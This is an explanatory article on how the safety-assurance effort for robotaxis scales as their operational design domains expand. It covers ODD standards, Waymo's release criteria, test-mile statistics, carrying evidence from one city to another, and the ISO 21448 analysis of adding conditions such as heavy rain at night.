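# How the work of assuring autonomous vehicles grows as their operational design domains expand

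## What an operational design domain is and what it means to widen one

An autonomous vehicle drives itself only under conditions its developer has stated in advance, such as certain roads, weather, speeds and hours of the day. Engineers call these conditions the vehicle's operational design domain, or ODD. A vehicle that meets conditions outside its ODD during a trip should bring itself to a safe stop. Developers usually begin with a small domain and widen it over several years. Each time, they and often a regulator have to decide whether the vehicle is still safe enough. The amount of new work this decision takes affects how fast robotaxis can spread and what they cost, but it is still an open question.

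Most definitions go back to J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that sets out six levels of driving automation. In the 2021 version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, issued jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a Level 3 system does all the driving but may ask a human to take over. A Level 4 system must handle its own failures by reaching a stable stop, and a Level 5 system has no ODD limits. Robotaxis are Level 4, so they are capable of driverless operation, which means driving on public roads, with or without passengers, when no human in the vehicle is responsible for taking over.

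J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions for which a system or feature is specifically designed. These include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE never defines "operating condition", and that people confuse the domain with the document describing it. A domain may contain endlessly many situations, while the document is a short list of statements such as "motorways only, no pedestrians, up to 60 km/h". He also stresses that an ODD belongs to a particular system and changes when that system's sensors change. ISO uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the city where the vehicle will work, which may well contain things the vehicle was not designed to handle.

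ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), has three groups of attributes for describing an operational design domain. The right-hand column below fills them in for an imaginary robotaxi.

| Group | What belongs to it | Entry for an imaginary robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements (fixed surroundings) | Roads, lanes, junctions, signs, bridges, zones on a map | City streets with marked lanes and speed limits up to 35 mph, inside a mapped boundary; no freeways |
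| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light, data connection | Day and night; rain below 2.5 mm an hour; no fog, snow or ice |
| Dynamic elements (moving traffic) | Other road users and the vehicle itself | Ordinary traffic with pedestrians and cyclists; own speed at most 35 mph |

Under ISO 34503, a general attribute includes everything beneath it, so a developer who writes "rain" without a figure accepts every intensity of rain. A zone on the map likewise includes everything inside it that the developer has not explicitly excluded. Attributes can also depend on one another. ISO gives the example of a system that may drive at 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the range of a single parameter is often evident, but its connections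 with other parameters can be almost impossible to define beforehand, for instance where they depend on the weather.

Real ODDs can be much broader than the imaginary one. The ODD in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator by Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit, at every hour and in all rain and fog. It excludes widespread snow or ice on the roadway, and a map marks the territory. These are outer limits, and Waymo may hold some or all of its cars to narrower ones at particular hours or in particular weather. A company with such a permit can start driving in denser fog without amending it, so permits are a poor record of how the domain in actual use has grown.

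### Why a learned driver needs testing in its conditions of use

Engineers can specify a conventional brake controller in writing, input by input, and then check that it does what they wrote. Nobody can write a comparable rule for picking out every pedestrian in a camera image, so developers collect labelled examples and train a neural network until its outputs fit them. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition in which an AI model produces its inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Such models can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, too many for a person to follow, and a slight change of input can alter the output significantly. Inspecting the network therefore gives an engineer little reason to trust it in fog, and most of the evidence has to come from observing the system in fog, on the road or in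 simulation.

Machine learning explains only part of this, as Nolte and colleagues argue through much of their paper. In their example, a pedestrian steps out from between two parked cars, and the developers had never specified that a parked car can hide a person. A hand-coded planner would have had the same gap. The open world produces situations that nobody listed, whatever software the vehicle runs. Engineers can still write useful requirements for the vehicle as a whole, such as obeying the traffic code and not hitting pedestrians, but they lack a complete list of the situations in which those requirements must hold and a readable account of how the networks will meet them.

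The ODD limits both difficulties. ISO 34503 makes analysing the ODD one of the first steps in testing. Engineers derive scenarios from it, then test inside the domain, across its boundary and beyond it. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, argue that a clearly bounded domain can substantially reduce the physical testing a developer needs, because there are fewer situations to explore. By the same reasoning, a wider domain should need more testing, but the argument doesn't show how much more, or whether every kind of widening adds to it.

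### Three meanings of wider scope

Companies and reporters use "expansion" for changes that have little in common. Waymo distinguishes them in its internal approvals. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) explains that the company approves a system for a context with four parts: the vehicle and how it operates, the ODD in scope, the locations and the size of the deployment. The last three correspond to variety of conditions, service area and fleet mileage.

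Variety of conditions is the number of different kinds of road, weather and traffic inside the ODD. Adding freeways to a domain of city streets increases it. Speeds are higher, traffic merges from ramps, and a car that stops in its lane is in far more danger than on a side street. New conditions can also expose weaknesses that did not appear on earlier roads (engineers call these triggering conditions). Waymo's staff have to prepare as well. Favarò and colleagues give freeways as an example of an expansion for which the company separately reviews its operations and incident handling.

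The service area is the territory where the vehicles operate. A company that adds suburbs much like those it already serves enlarges this area but barely changes the variety of conditions its vehicles face. For example, between March and November 2025, Waymo's approved ODD in California gained territory that included San Diego and Sacramento, while the descriptions of roads, speeds, weather and hours stayed the same. A company may not begin service in all of its approved territory immediately. When the state's utilities regulator gave the last approval for the new territory in August 2026, Waymo said it would not launch in all of it right away, as *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports. Additions to the area in use can still be quick. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one that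 took in parts of California, Tennessee and Florida within a week.

Fleet mileage is the total distance the approved vehicles drive. Putting more cars on the same streets raises it without adding new kinds of road or enlarging the area. Suppose a vehicle meets a rare event, such as a car coming the wrong way up a ramp, once in ten million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a week will meet it about every ten weeks. A fleet that drives four million will meet it about every two and a half weeks, although no single car has become more dangerous. For this reason, Waymo sets a maximum fleet mileage when it approves a deployment, which limits the expected harm while the company is still learning how the system performs.

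The three are easier to separate in principle than in practice. Favarò and colleagues point out that two cities can fall under the same ODD and still differ, because one gets heavier rain than the other within the permitted range. New territory may therefore change how often a vehicle meets a condition even if it adds no condition to the list. California's legal definition of an ODD blurs the distinction further because it includes the geographic area itself. The "expanded operational design domain" in Waymo's filing adds territory but no new driving conditions. Waymo reports there that its technology is "highly transferable to new environments". It also states that it completes a validation process before it begins driverless operation in any new area, so even territory that adds no listed conditions takes some work.

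### What assurance consumes

Assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its ODD. No road vehicle is free of risk, so assurance concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer has taken its safety measures. An acceptance criterion sets how low that risk must be, or what other condition must be met, before the system may go on the road. Developers apply these criteria to a release, a particular version of the software and hardware that they approve for road use. Waymo committed in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) to determining readiness before it deployed in new environments or under new operating conditions.

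Waymo now reviews each candidate release against twelve criteria. Its staff analyse hazards and cyberattacks and verify written requirements. They also run scenarios in which another road user causes a conflict, and compare the system's response with a reference model of behaviour. They predict collisions per million miles and compare the result with a human benchmark. Other criteria cover traffic law, pedestrians and cyclists, cars that stop where they should not, software faults, and monitoring of the fleet after release. Each method has an owner who writes a report on the release. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation based on the reports, and a safety board decides. A separate team maintains the safety case, which is the structured argument that the whole procedure works as intended.

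All this takes test miles, scenarios, analysis, staff, money, calendar time and monitoring after release, which together make up assurance effort. They need not rise and fall together, partly because one can replace another. Waymo's collision prediction combines collisions on the road with simulated outcomes of near misses, and a developer that relies more on simulation may drive fewer test miles but spend more on computing and analysts. Developers can also reuse results from one ODD, place or release to support a claim about another, a practice known as transfer of evidence. This reduces the miles they need to drive, but somebody has to show that the old results still apply. Spending more cannot always shorten the schedule, because a company that wants to test in Michigan snow has to wait for winter.

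Some of the checking can also happen after approval, because Waymo may release a new version to part of the fleet and watch it closely before extending it further. The criteria also differ in how much they depend on scope. Favarò and colleagues write that the context influences the type and number of requirements to verify, but their cybersecurity criterion contains no such provision. A fall in test miles per new city would therefore be weak evidence that assurance as a whole took less work.

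### The candidates for what drives the effort

If learned driving systems take a lot of work to assure because they are deployed broadly, that work should increase when a developer adds freeways or snow to the domain of an otherwise unchanged system, and should stay roughly level while the domain stays the same. The claim is also incomplete without a definition of breadth, which could mean the variety of conditions, the area covered or the miles driven. Each of these could have a different effect on the work, or none.

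One rival explanation for the growth in assurance work is the size of the neural network. Larger networks are harder to inspect, and if size were the main cause, a developer who installed a larger network would have more assurance work even on the same streets. Another explanation is the number of behaviours the vehicle must perform. Safety engineers describe these as behavioural competencies, such as responding to pedestrians and cyclists, and use them to set pass-fail criteria. If a robotaxi starts using driveways for pickups, its developer must show that it can do so safely, even if it stays in the same neighbourhood.

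The frequency of releases could matter more than either. Waymo's review applies to each candidate release, so a developer that releases twelve versions a year would need twelve reviews, even if the ODD stayed the same. The work also depends on the level of safety that regulators, the public or the company itself demand. Showing that a vehicle crashes about as often as a human driver requires less evidence than showing that it crashes a tenth as often, because rarer events take more driving to observe. Outsiders have trouble judging how much the required level of safety adds to Waymo's work, because Favarò and colleagues leave the company's numerical targets out of their paper. They think that industry and regulators still have to agree on minimum benchmarks.

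Developers seldom change only one of these things at a time, so the explanations are hard to tell apart. Adding freeways means adding new behaviours as well as new roads, and a new capability normally arrives in a new release. Even when Waymo enlarged its California map without changing the stated driving conditions, it received permission at the same time to deploy a new vehicle, the Ojai.

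## How many test miles a wider domain requires in statistical theory

Suppose a developer's only evidence of safety came from driving. It would drive a finished vehicle and count serious crashes until the record was long enough to show that the vehicle was safe. Real developers also use many other kinds of evidence, as Waymo's twelve criteria show. The number of miles this would take is still a good baseline, because anyone can repeat the calculation for a wider domain and see how the result changes.

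### The zero-failure rule

Let A be the highest acceptable rate of some harm, for example deaths per mile. The usual model for rare events is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that they occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. A vehicle whose true rate is exactly A can expect A × d deaths in d miles, and its chance of having none is e^(−A × d). The developer chooses a small probability α, the significance level, and drives far enough that a vehicle at the limit would have no more than that chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−A × d) equal to α and solving for the distance gives

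d = −ln(α) / A

If the vehicle covers d = −ln(α)/A miles without a death, the developer can claim with confidence 1 − α that its death rate is no higher than A per mile. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the vehicle must drive about three times the average distance between deaths at the acceptable rate. The 95% means that a vehicle with an unacceptable rate would fail this test at least 95 times in 100, not that a vehicle that passes is 95% likely to be safe.

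The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An autonomous vehicle would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate trial and use a binomial formula, but the answer is the same. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same test would take far less driving, 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. The human death rate has changed little. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and the required distance at between 214 and 272 million miles.

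These minimum distances assume a perfect record. If the test plan allows for one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles under the same model. Even a vehicle that is safer than required can easily fail. One with half the permitted death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance. Raising the required level of safety adds still more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that vehicles would have to drive 11 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

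The formula does not include the size of the operational design domain. A shuttle confined to one sunny business park and a car meant for every road in America need the same 275 million miles if both must meet the same A. BMW's first Level 3 system works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assured this system. Even for this narrow domain, they reject proof by road testing alone as an "approval trap" that would take a substantial fleet and many years.

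The formula is also the same whether engineers wrote the driving software by hand or trained it. With a trained system, though, the argument for safety has to rely more on the record of actual driving, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

The breadth of the domain can still affect A. Kalra and Paddock used the death rate for all American driving because they were considering a vehicle that could go anywhere, and they note that a more limited vehicle needs a different human benchmark. If people driving on the roads of a narrow domain caused half as many deaths per mile as the national average, A would be half as large and the required distance would double to 550 million miles. Expanding the domain to more dangerous roads would then raise A and shorten the test.

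The formula also assumes that the vehicle stays the same and that its test miles resemble the miles it will later drive. A developer that applied it strictly would restart its mile count with every release. Driving 275 million miles in sunny Phoenix would provide little evidence of the vehicle's safety in Boston in January.

### Where the variety of conditions enters

How many more miles a wider domain requires depends on what the developer has to prove about the new condition. Under the strictest requirement, the vehicle must meet the limit separately in every kind of condition, so k kinds of condition require k times the basic distance. Three kinds of road, four kinds of weather and two kinds of light make 24 combinations, which would require 6.6 billion test miles to show that the vehicle meets the limit for deaths, or about 94 million for reported injuries.

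The developer doesn't need a stricter significance level for each test. To be approved, a vehicle that is unacceptable in fog must still pass the fog test, and its chance of doing so is at most 5% however many other tests there are. But a good vehicle could now fail any of 24 tests by chance. Even one with a tenth of the permitted death rate would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing them all, so the developer would need either a much safer vehicle or longer tests that tolerate some deaths.

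The theory does not fix the value of k. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an example of a single "operational slice": a signalised city junction, by day, in the dry, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software. The same junction in the next speed band is another slice. At that level of detail, a city has thousands of slices, and proving each one separately by driving is infeasible. A developer that insists on separate proof for broad categories has to argue that the vehicle behaves similarly throughout each category.

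The test distance grows if developers wait for a new condition to occur in ordinary driving. If the condition accounts for a share p of that driving, the vehicle must drive on average 1/p miles to collect one mile in it. If snow covers the road for 2% of the mileage, collecting 275 million miles in snow would take almost 14 billion miles of ordinary driving. If a quarter of the driving is at night, and snow is equally likely by day and by night, snowy nights make up 0.5% of the mileage, and collecting the same distance in them would take 55 billion miles. The same drive can collect miles in many conditions, so the total depends on the rarest one. Developers can shorten the distance by sending cars where it snows, but the test mileage then no longer has the mix of conditions that passengers will meet.

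The least demanding answer is that only the average over the whole widened domain must stay below A. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe risk in this way: multiply the probability of a crash in each scenario by its consequences and by how often the scenario occurs, then add up the results over the ODD. Suppose the new condition will make up a share w of the mileage, and the vehicle's rate in its old domain is known to be r. The average meets the limit if the rate in the new condition is no higher than

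(A − (1 − w) × r) / w

If a vehicle's death rate is below A in the old domain, its developer can use that margin to allow a rate above A in the new one. The table shows this calculation for a vehicle that causes half the permitted deaths in its old domain, with A set at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Share of mileage in the new condition | Death rate allowed there | Death-free miles needed there |
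|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5 × A | 5.4 million |
| 5% | 10.5 × A | 26 million |
| 20% | 3 × A | 92 million |
| 50% | 1.5 × A | 183 million |
| 100% | A | 275 million |

Under this criterion a rare condition takes few test miles to add, whereas it takes the most when each condition must be proved separately by ordinary driving. The saving depends on the vehicle doing better than A in the old domain. A vehicle that only just meets A there needs 275 million miles in the new condition, whatever that condition's share. Showing that the old rate is half of A would itself take 550 million death-free miles under the zero-failure rule. The developer also has to seek out the new condition. At a share of 5%, collecting 26 million miles in it by ordinary driving means driving more than 500 million in all, while proving the average for the whole widened domain from scratch would take only 275 million.

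Averaging can hide a high risk in the new condition, as the second column shows. With a share of 5%, the vehicle could kill people in that condition at more than ten times the acceptable rate, or about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, and still pass. The average would then understate the risk to somebody who rides mostly in that condition. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, distinguish the risk in a single scenario from the average risk to society and hold that developers must consider both.

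The average also depends on each condition's share of the mileage, which can change with the service. If the company later moves cars to a colder city and the new condition grows from 5% to 50% of the mileage, a vehicle at the permitted limit would reach 5.5 times A overall, even though its driving had not changed. A more cautious developer could set a ceiling for every condition as well as a limit on the average. A ceiling of twice A, for instance, would require about 137 million test miles in the new condition, however rare it is.

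The same addition to an ODD may require 5 million test miles or several billion, depending on the acceptance criterion. Anyone who claims that breadth makes these systems expensive to assure needs to specify the criterion.

### Ways to reduce the distance

The zero-failure rule appears in an annex to ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by the limits of a system that has not malfunctioned. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, where the danger is that the car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. Engineers take the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, lower it by a safety factor if they wish, and convert it into a test distance with the formula above.

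A single instance of unintended braking during the test fails it. The engineers can't make up for it by driving further, because each extension would give a bad system another chance to pass by luck. The standard doesn't set a confidence level, and raising it from 95% to 99% would lengthen the drive by just over half.

For higher levels of automation, this method requires test distances too long for anyone to drive. The Darmstadt team, funded by the car-parts supplier Continental, therefore searched the literature for ways to reduce the distance and rated ten of them. The team acknowledges that the ratings are its own judgement.

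| Method | How it reduces the driving | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking down the acceptance criterion | Allows for the fact that not every error leads to harm | Misleading if engineers overlook dependencies between the probabilities |
| Breaking down the hazardous behaviour | Measures how often a trigger occurs and, separately, how often the system then errs | Figures from an earlier system may not hold for a new one |
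| Redundancy | Tests independent channels separately, each against an easier target | The channels may share a weakness |
| Less certainty | Accepts lower confidence or a smaller safety factor | Weakens the claim; does not formally count as a reduction method |
| Sequential testing | Evaluates results as they arrive, so a failure need not restart the test | Gives its guarantee only if engineers set the hypotheses strictly enough |
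| Bayesian statistics | Adds knowledge from before the test | No standard way of putting that knowledge into numbers |
| High-yield routes | Concentrates on demanding roads, then corrects for the bias | No published reduction worked out for road tests |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from close calls to crashes | Sensitive to how engineers measure closeness |
| Replaying recorded drives | Runs new software on old sensor data | No validated method for changed sensors |
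| Scenario-based testing | Runs selected situations in simulation or on a track | No agreed coverage threshold or direct conversion into miles |

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of these can fully replace road testing. They expect scenario-based testing to become very important, but developers would still need road data to check that the scenarios cover what happens in traffic. In practice, the amount of driving is a matter of judgement. A draft of another ISO document suggests that a Level 3 system needs about as much real-world test driving as a good human-supervised Level 2 system, a conclusion that does not follow from the formula.

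Redundancy can reduce the required testing the most. In an example from BMW, three sensors watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. Engineers record 1,000 encounters, in which one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If the sensors fail independently, at least two should miss the same pedestrian about once in 90,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing whether the whole car stops, the engineers would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

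The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which they may not do in a new condition. If fog blinds the camera and the lidar together, a calculation made in clear weather will be far too optimistic. The engineers therefore need more encounters in fog, perhaps only another thousand, and evidence about how the failures coincide. Most of the other methods in the table also rely on evidence that may not carry over to a new domain. Recorded drives from Arizona contain no snow to replay, and a trigger's frequency may differ between cities.

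### Carrying old miles into a new environment

The calculations so far either ignore the old record when a vehicle enters a new condition or use it only through a known average. Zhao and other researchers, many of them at City, University of London, have tried to estimate how strongly a safe record in one environment supports a claim of safety in another. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in.

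When failures are very rare, the result depends heavily on the assessor's starting belief, because a record with no failures contains little information. The group's remedy, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then uses whichever starting belief consistent with those gives the least favourable result.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an assessor who is 90% confident, before any road test, that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The vehicle then needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, for the assessor to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

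They then move the vehicle from City A, where it has driven those 69 million miles, to City B. The target in City B is again human parity with 95% confidence. Everything now depends on how sure the assessor is that City B is no more dangerous for this vehicle than City A:

- With complete certainty, all the old miles count and the vehicle needs no more.
- With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million death-free miles in City B.
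- With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million.

A one per cent doubt requires so many test miles because, in the least favourable case, the vehicle is almost flawless in City A and just misses the standard in City B. Clean miles in City A are no evidence against this case, since they are what such a vehicle would produce, so only miles in City B can help rule it out. Past a certain point, more success in City A even lowers confidence that the vehicle meets the standard in City B, because a record that good is easier to explain if the vehicle is exceptionally well suited to City A.

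With 80% confidence, the vehicle needs more miles in City B than it originally needed in City A. Zhao and colleagues explain that the strong prior belief applied directly to City A, while for City B the assessor has only the weaker belief that the vehicle is no worse there. An assessor with good independent reasons to trust the vehicle in City B could use those instead.

The belief that City B is no worse therefore needs its own evidence. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes what would support it. The paper calculates the overall probability of failure by multiplying the frequency of each kind of situation by the probability that the system fails in it, then adding the results. If the system is unchanged, fails with the same probability in each kind of situation as before, and meets the difficult kinds less often, it must do at least as well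 in the new place. The assessor can check the frequencies against weather and traffic data, but it is harder to establish that the failure probabilities are the same, because rain in one city may come with road markings that the vehicle has never encountered.

The same sum gives a limit for a somewhat harder city. Suppose rain makes up 5% of the driving in the old city and 15% in the new one, and no other kind of situation becomes more than three times as frequent. If the vehicle drives as well in each kind of situation as it did in the old city, its overall failure rate can at most triple. Evidence from the old city that the vehicle fails at a third of the permitted rate would therefore be enough for the new one. But if the new city has snow and the old one had none, the ratio of new to old frequency is infinite, and the old record sets no limit.

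Statistical theory treats a larger service area differently from a greater variety of conditions. Test miles from the old domain can still count as evidence in a new place where the same conditions occur in different proportions. If the new place adds a condition that was absent from the old domain, an assessor needs some other argument that the vehicle can handle it.

The newest work of this kind has the same limitation. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Adverse scenarios fall from 14% of the total to 9%, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. The vehicle has completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the assessor's confidence that the vehicle fails in at most one scenario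 in a thousand from 84.4% to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds very little. A developer widening an ODD usually goes from summer to winter, where it is doubtful that the new conditions are no worse.

Standards can be stricter than this. Salako, Strigini and Zhao write that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, allows past operation to count as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They call this rule too strict because a small change seldom ruins a system's reliability.

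For conventional software, *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) proposes avoiding this by adjusting a reliability bound according to how often each segment of the program runs in the new use. That would help little with a neural network, which performs much the same operations on a foggy image as on a clear one, so how often each part runs indicates almost nothing about how far the new use differs from the old.

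In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) calculate what claims a test can support when its mix of situations differs from the mix in service. Their method does not depend on the code. Either way, the developer needs to know which conditions the old miles contained. Salako and Muhammad show that records of the number of failures, but not their type, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

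### When the fleet grows and the domain stays the same

The zero-failure rule does not include fleet mileage, because a limit on deaths per mile does not depend on fleet size. Fleet mileage matters when the acceptance criterion concerns total harm. Suppose a company wants a 90% chance of a year without a death. If its fleet drives 52 million miles a year, the death rate must be no higher than one in about 490 million miles. If the fleet drives four times as far, the maximum rate is a quarter as high, and proving it by driving takes four times as many test miles.

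*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) sets out a plan for expanding a fleet gradually. The company calculates how many more miles its fleet can drive before the probability of an accident exceeds an agreed level, rather than trying to prove a tiny death rate before release. Each accident-free mile extends that distance, and the company can use the extension to put more cars on the road. A larger fleet covers the distance sooner, so the period for which the company can be confident grows more slowly than it would with a fixed number of cars. Waymo's cap on fleet mileage has a similar purpose.

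The plan spreads the work of assurance over the life of the fleet, and at the start it needs only enough confidence for a small pilot. It assumes that every trip has the same probability of an accident, which is a reasonable approximation when the developer adds cars on the same streets. If the fleet starts driving in snow partway through, the old trips no longer represent the new ones, and the developer must again argue how much the old trips should count.

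## What each new road or weather condition adds under ISO 21448

A developer who has a test distance knows how far to drive in a new condition, but not what to look for there. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), guides that part of the work. It covers dangers that arise because the specification's writers overlooked a situation or because a part performs inadequately, such as a camera that detects too little in the dark.

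ISO 21448 divides the scenarios a vehicle may meet into four areas, depending on whether engineers have identified the scenario and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in it. The table gives an example of each for an imaginary robotaxi.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops for a pedestrian at a lit crossing | Low sun hides a red light from the camera |
| Unknown | An odd parade float that nobody thought of, which the car would pass safely | A reflection that nobody thought of, which the car would take for an open lane |

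Under ISO 21448, engineers try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. They deal with known hazards by improving the vehicle or restricting its use. They have to find unknown hazards first, through analysis or driving, and can only estimate how many are left. Adding a condition to the ODD brings in scenarios that were previously outside it. The developer may know a few of them from earlier work, but most start out unknown.

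### Heavy rain at night, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi drives on dry nights and in heavy rain by day, at up to 35 mph, and its developer wants to add heavy rain at night. The ODD already includes darkness and heavy rain separately, so the developer can reuse more of its earlier work than for most additions.

The cycle starts with specification and design. The developer rewrites the ODD and works out what the vehicle must do in the new condition. A vehicle that needs half a second to react and can brake at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road stops from 35 mph in about 38 metres. The developer already has this figure from daytime rain, but the sensors must now detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at that distance, through rain and by headlamp light.

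Next, engineers identify hazardous behaviours of the whole vehicle, such as braking for no reason or failing to brake for a person. The existing list carries over almost unchanged, but engineers may need to re-evaluate the behaviours on it. Betschinske and colleagues explain in their summary of the standard that engineers can set a behaviour aside if its consequences are generally controllable or harmless. Brief, needless braking may qualify on a dry afternoon, when the driver behind can easily react, but not on a wet night. Some of the new evaluation may already exist, because the standard does not confine the hazard analysis to the ODD. For example, the developer should have considered before the first release that heavy rain could start suddenly during a drive on a dry night.

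The engineers then set an acceptance criterion for each hazardous behaviour that remains and carry out the later steps separately for each one. The standard allows them to justify the criterion by reducing the risk as far as is reasonably possible, keeping it small compared with people's natural death rate, showing that the system prevents more harm than it causes, or matching the safety of an existing system. A limit on the average risk over the whole ODD can stay the same when rainy nights are added, but the developer has to estimate what share of the mileage will fall on them. Comparing the system with human drivers in heavy rain after dark requires new data on how often people crash and how far they drive in those conditions.

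Most of the new analysis is a search for weaknesses and triggering conditions. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. On a rainy night, headlights reflected in the asphalt might look like oncoming traffic, street lamps might smear across a wet lens, and lane markings might disappear under a film of water. Engineers can take some candidate conditions from their work on dry nights and wet days, but not the reflected headlights, which require both darkness and water.

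The search for triggering conditions also has no natural end. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, notes that no mature method exists for identifying them systematically. Wan proposes a structured vocabulary that links scenarios, weaknesses and hazardous manoeuvres. It can help engineers notice missing links between items they have entered, but it can't identify a phenomenon they have left out.

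If the analysis reveals an unacceptable weakness, the engineers modify the system, update its specification and repeat the cycle. They might fit a heated camera cover, retrain the perception network on more images of rainy nights, or limit the speed. At 25 mph the car stops in about 21 metres, so its sensors need little more than half the range.

The remaining option is to exclude the condition from the operational design domain. Shakeri cites Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 motorway system for speeds up to 60 km/h, which asks the driver to take over in heavy rain. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it has to reach a safe stop in rain it was not approved for. Excluding a condition therefore still takes some work.

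Retraining the network for rainy nights may also change how it drives on dry afternoons, whereas a speed limit for rainy nights would not. After retraining, the developer can reuse the old scenarios and pass criteria but has to run the tests again.

The engineers now choose test methods and targets, and test the known scenarios. Existing tests of the planning software are the easiest to reuse, because a planner that receives correct positions for the surrounding traffic should respond the same way by day and by night. The engineers still need to check what it does when those positions flicker or arrive late. Perception tests are mostly new, and replaying old recordings helps only if the fleet has already recorded heavy rain at night.

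The standard recommends looking for unknown scenarios through exploratory driving in real traffic and long-term fleet tests. The developer therefore needs to take supervised cars on unscripted drives on rainy nights. Existing records from dry nights help with whatever does not depend on the rain, such as how pedestrians behave outside bars at closing time.

The results go into an evaluation of whether the residual risk is acceptable, which ends with a recommendation for or against release. The developer can keep the structure of the old argument, but the conclusion has to cover the wider domain. After release, the developer monitors the fleet and checks, among other things, whether its estimate of residual risk was accurate. It needs new metrics for the added condition, such as the number of late detections at each intensity of rain after dark.

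### How many conditions there are

This cycle would be manageable if an ODD contained a few dozen conditions, but drawing a small boundary on the map does not ensure that. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, argue that validation takes far more than such a geofence. They list the considerations they had found relevant in a variety of autonomous vehicle projects. The ODD factors alone fill eight groups, which include terrain, weather, traffic rules, local customs, communications and the freshness of the map. Ten more groups cover objects, seven cover events, and separate lists cover the vehicle's own manoeuvres and its faults.

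A boundary removes some entries. A service confined to a few flat districts may have no steep hills, no farm machinery and only one style of traffic signal. But most entries can occur inside any boundary, because a geofence fixes the permanent features of the roads but rules out almost nothing that can happen on them. Koopman and Fratrik mention glare, downed power lines, water-filled potholes, funeral processions, spilled cargo, children, people under the influence of drugs or alcohol, and civilians who direct traffic.

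Koopman and Fratrik want developers to account for every combination of ODD factors, objects and events, manoeuvres and faults, either by excluding it or by showing that the vehicle can handle it. They warn against dismissing a combination as unlikely, because in a large fleet some vehicle will meet it. Their lists come from experience rather than failure statistics, and they give no figures for how many combinations are more dangerous than their separate parts would suggest. They acknowledge that many vehicles don't need to address the whole list because their ODD is limited.

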